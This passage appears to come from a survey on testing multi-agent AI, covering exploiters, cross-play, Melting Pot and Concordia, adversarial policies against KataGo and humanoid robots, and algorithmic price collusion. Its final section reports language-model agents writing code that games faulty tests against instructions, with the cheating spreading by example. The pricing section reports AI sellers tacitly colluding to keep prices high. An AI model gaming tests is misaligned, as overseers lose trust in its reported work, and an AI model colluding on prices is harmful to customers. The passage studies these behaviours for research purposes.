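| Lenient | 2.0 and 2.0 | 1.0 and 1.0 | 1.6 and 2.2 | 2.0 and 2.0 |
| Reciprocal | 2.0 and 2.0 | 1.0 and 1.0 | 1.0 and 1.0 | 2.0 and 2.0 |
| Clannish | 2.0 and 2.0 | 1.0 and 1.0 | 1.0 and 1.0 | 2.2 and 1.6 |

All four agents get a perfect score in self-play. But a defector exploits Trusting, and an extorter exploits both Trusting and Lenient. Clannish is itself an extorter. When it plays a constant cooperator, the total reward is 3.8, close to the maximum of 4, so only the partner's lower reward reveals the extortion.

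A fixed list of partners can also miss faults that a trained exploiter would find. An exploiter could learn to defect against Lenient in every second round, which would give it 2.5 and leave Lenient with 1. Against Clannish, the exploiter would do best by cooperating, so Clannish would pass the third test despite being an extorter.

### Cross-play and trained exploiters

*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) reports large cross-play tests in the kitchen game Overcooked. In complicated kitchens, agents trained by self-play scored very low with agents from other runs. In simpler kitchens, the runs often arrived at the same strategy, so cross-play between them went well, but the same agents often scored close to zero with partners trained by other algorithms. The procedure includes unfamiliar partners because good cross-play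 between runs of one algorithm does not show that agents can work with partners trained differently.

Cooperation between language models can also depend on who their partners are. Tewolde and colleagues found that repeating a game led models to cooperate, but that this cooperation fell drastically when co-players varied.

Training an exploiter is straightforward when one agent's gain is the other's loss. In other games, the designer has to choose the exploiter's reward carefully, because an exploiter rewarded for lowering the tested agent's score may sabotage the game. In Overcooked, agents trained to score badly with outsiders stood in front of the plate dispenser so that nobody could finish a dish. Testers learn nothing about the tested agent from this, because no agent could do well with such a partner.

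An exploiter that maximises its own reward from the game will find ways to profit from the tested agent. To find failures of coordination as well, Lauffer and colleagues let the adversary, agent 2, minimise agent 1's return, but only with policies that would be a best response to some possible partner $\tilde\pi^1$:

$$\min_{\pi^2}V^1(\pi^1,\pi^2)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \pi^2\in\mathrm{BR}(\tilde\pi^1)\ \text{for some}\ \tilde\pi^1.$$

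Suppose an agent and an adversary each get 1 for choosing the same side of a corridor and 0 for choosing different sides. The adversary can also block the corridor, which gives each of them -1. An unconstrained adversary always blocks. The constraint rules this out because blocking is never a best response. Against an agent that always goes left, the constrained adversary goes right, which exposes a fault the agent can correct.

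They enforce the constraint by training the adversary to maximise its own reward with a partner called the manipulator. The manipulator differentiates through the adversary's learning step, as LOLA does, to steer the adversary towards policies that do badly with the tested agent. In one kitchen, an agent that scored 240 in self-play scored only 4.6 with an adversary trained this way. The agent had learned to expect both cooks to circle clockwise, but the adversary went anticlockwise.

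A successful exploiter proves that a weakness exists, but an unsuccessful one may just have trained too little, so the designer should report how much computation the exploiter used. A high ranking among existing agents does not show that an agent is hard to exploit. In the fighting game Street Fighter, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) froze the highest-rated agents from two training methods and trained exploiters against them. The exploiters succeeded in at least 91% of games. In a similar test, new learners found no way to exploit the language models trained with Advantage Alignment.

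Switching off the mechanism shows whether the behavior depends on it. When Baumann and colleagues removed their planner, for instance, cooperation lasted in the stag hunt but collapsed in the prisoner's dilemma. Message channels need the more careful tests described earlier.

### Unfamiliar partners in Melting Pot and Concordia

Melting Pot is an established suite of games for testing agents with unfamiliar partners. Each test scenario combines a game that the agents have trained on with a background population of unfamiliar bots. In resident mode, the tested agents are the majority and have to keep cooperating when strangers arrive. In visitor mode, they are the minority and have to fit in with the bots. In the suite's version of Cleanup, one bot cleans only when others are cleaning, so it wouldn't help a group of agents that only harvest.

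*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports on a 2023 contest that used four games for 7 to 16 players and 51 scenarios that the contestants had not seen. Eight of the 23 teams in the final beat the best earlier baseline. Some of the successful entries used hand-written rules, so a good score doesn't show that agents learned to cooperate by reinforcement.

The main score was the average return of the tested agents, so an agent like Clannish could raise it by extorting cooperative bots. The organisers chose scenarios in which agents could reach their goals while raising everyone's total return, but agents could still do well at others' expense. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* therefore also compares the tested agents' returns with the bots' returns, and a designer who uses the suite should do the same.

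Researchers still use Melting Pot. In October 2026, *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* reported that an agent that predicts its partner's intentions did better than the other methods tested in the suite's cooperative mining game. The test covered only one two-player game, so it was much narrower than the contest.

The Concordia contest applied the same design to language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes its five text-based settings, which include haggling between fruit merchants, a strike, and an alliance between two villages. Every team had to use the same model, Gemma 2 with nine billion parameters, and wrote only the code around it, so no team could win by paying for a stronger model.

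The 25 teams' agents averaged 0.43 in unseen scenarios, on a scale from 0 (the worst possible result) to 1 (the best). Only five did significantly better than the baseline agent. Agents scored 10 to 20 percentage points lower when a scenario required skills such as persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behavior. Several contestants said their agents had scored much higher in the scenarios available during development, which suggests the contestants had fitted their agents to those scenarios. The contest took place in 2024 with a small model, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

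### Adversarial policies

A strong agent can lose to an opponent that plays badly but confuses it. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues showed this in *Adversarial Policies* (2019) with simulated humanoid robots that had trained by self-play for at least 680 million steps. They froze the robots' policies and used reinforcement learning to train new opponents against them for 20 million steps.

In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. An ordinary blocker won 47% of episodes, while an adversarial one won 86% without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and seeing this made the runner move badly.

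To confirm that the runner's observations were the cause, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's real position from it. The runner then beat the adversarial blocker in 99% of episodes, but did worse than before against an ordinary one. The experiment is a good model for tests that switch off a mechanism, because it removes one route of influence and leaves the rest of the game unchanged.

Much stronger agents than these robots have the same weakness. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Their adversary, also trained by reinforcement learning, won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. The adversary was generally bad at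 Go, and human amateurs could beat it. Human experts also learned to use the trick.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences by training new attackers against each. A search of 64 "visits", or steps, before each move is enough for the Go program KataGo to play at a superhuman level.

| Defence | Defender's visits per move | New attacker's win rate |
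|---|---|---|
| Practice on hand-made attack positions, December 2023 network | 512 | 91% |
| The same, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| The same, with a different attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different kind of neural network (a vision transformer) | 65,536 | 78% |

The first two defences worked well against attacks they had trained on. After nine rounds, for example, the defender lost only a few percent of games to earlier attackers. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the defender, beat it in 81% of games. A designer who tested only the original attack would have missed this and concluded that the problem was solved. The new attacker's win rate fell to 4% when the defender used 4,096 visits, so the defence still made attacks harder.

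Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring. KataGo's developer, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, explained that there are a vast number of such positions, and that an attacker has little reason to look for more once it finds one that works. Each round of attack and defence therefore covers only a few of them. The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024.

With more than two agents, an attacker does not have to face its victim directly. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attack that works through agents that are neutral in the game. A defence designed for two opponents failed when the researchers changed the number of attackers and retrained them.

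### Sellers that learn to keep prices high

Competing sellers face a social dilemma. Each gains by undercutting the other, but both earn more if neither does. When they cooperate, their customers pay higher prices. This cooperation is called tacit collusion if the sellers never explicitly agree on prices.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had Q-learning agents set prices in a simulated market. The agents saw one another's previous prices but couldn't communicate, and each learned only from its own profit. The researchers measured collusion as

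$$\Delta=\frac{\bar\pi-\pi^N}{\pi^M-\pi^N},$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the average profit per seller, $\pi^N$ the profit in the equilibrium of a single round, and $\pi^M$ the profit if the sellers acted as a monopoly. In the main setting, two sellers reached 85% and four sellers 56%. When the researchers forced one seller to cut its price for a single round, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually went back to high prices. The sellers had learned by reinforcement to punish undercutting.

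One objection is that learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds, or centuries if prices changed once a day. Another is that the result depends on the learning rule. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2022) found high prices when sellers learned only about the price they had just charged, but prices much closer to the competitive level when sellers also worked out what other prices would have earned. *Artificial Collusion* (Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) analysed how the original algorithm works and found no immediate reason for alarm.

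High prices can also mean that the sellers haven't learned to compete. A designer can check for this by freezing one seller and training a new one against it. If the new seller profits from undercutting, the frozen one isn't punishing it effectively.

Language models don't need the long training period. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, told GPT-4 agents to maximise long-run profit in a similar market. Prices rose above the competitive level within runs of 300 rounds. Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how high prices went, and concern about starting a price war helped keep them high. The agents' weights stayed fixed, so this behavior came from their instructions and the price history, not from reinforcement learning in the market. The result answers the objection about speed, but GPT-4 is now several generations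 old, and the market was still a simulation.

### Cheating that spreads by example

Agents can also pick up unwanted behavior by seeing one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave language-model agents programming problems with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests. Agents that followed this rule could submit correct code and fail the faulty test, or report the fault. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions, labelled "accepted" if they passed the visible tests and "rejected" if not.

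The 17 experiments covered 20,111 agents, about 80% of which used a single model, GPT-5.6-Luna. The table gives its results from several experiments:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task, working alone | 7% |
| An empty record, and a statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
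| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |

The AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet a third of the agents that saw its decisions still cheated. Catching a cheat is therefore not enough to stop cheating if other agents can still see it. Agents probably take the "accepted" label as a sign that cheating is allowed and learn how to cheat from the code.

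All the models' weights were fixed during the experiments, so the cheating spread through context, not reinforcement learning. The effect also carried over to new problems. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents whose first record was also empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect disappeared without the conversation.

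Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours without any labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

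The results also differed by model. With a single accepted cheat in the record, 86% of GPT-4.1 agents cheated, up from 9%. The increase was smaller for GPT-5.6-Terra, where 58% cheated, up from 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. A designer therefore has to run this experiment on the model that the team will use.

Warnings from honest agents helped most when they came early. After one warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one already recorded as accepted. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests.

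Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they don't show how often cheating would start to spread on its own. Some reports describe such spread outside these experiments. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes fraudulent proofs that spread through a shared library. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a swarm of agents in which undesired behavior seems to have spread through a message board. But agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much they influenced one another.
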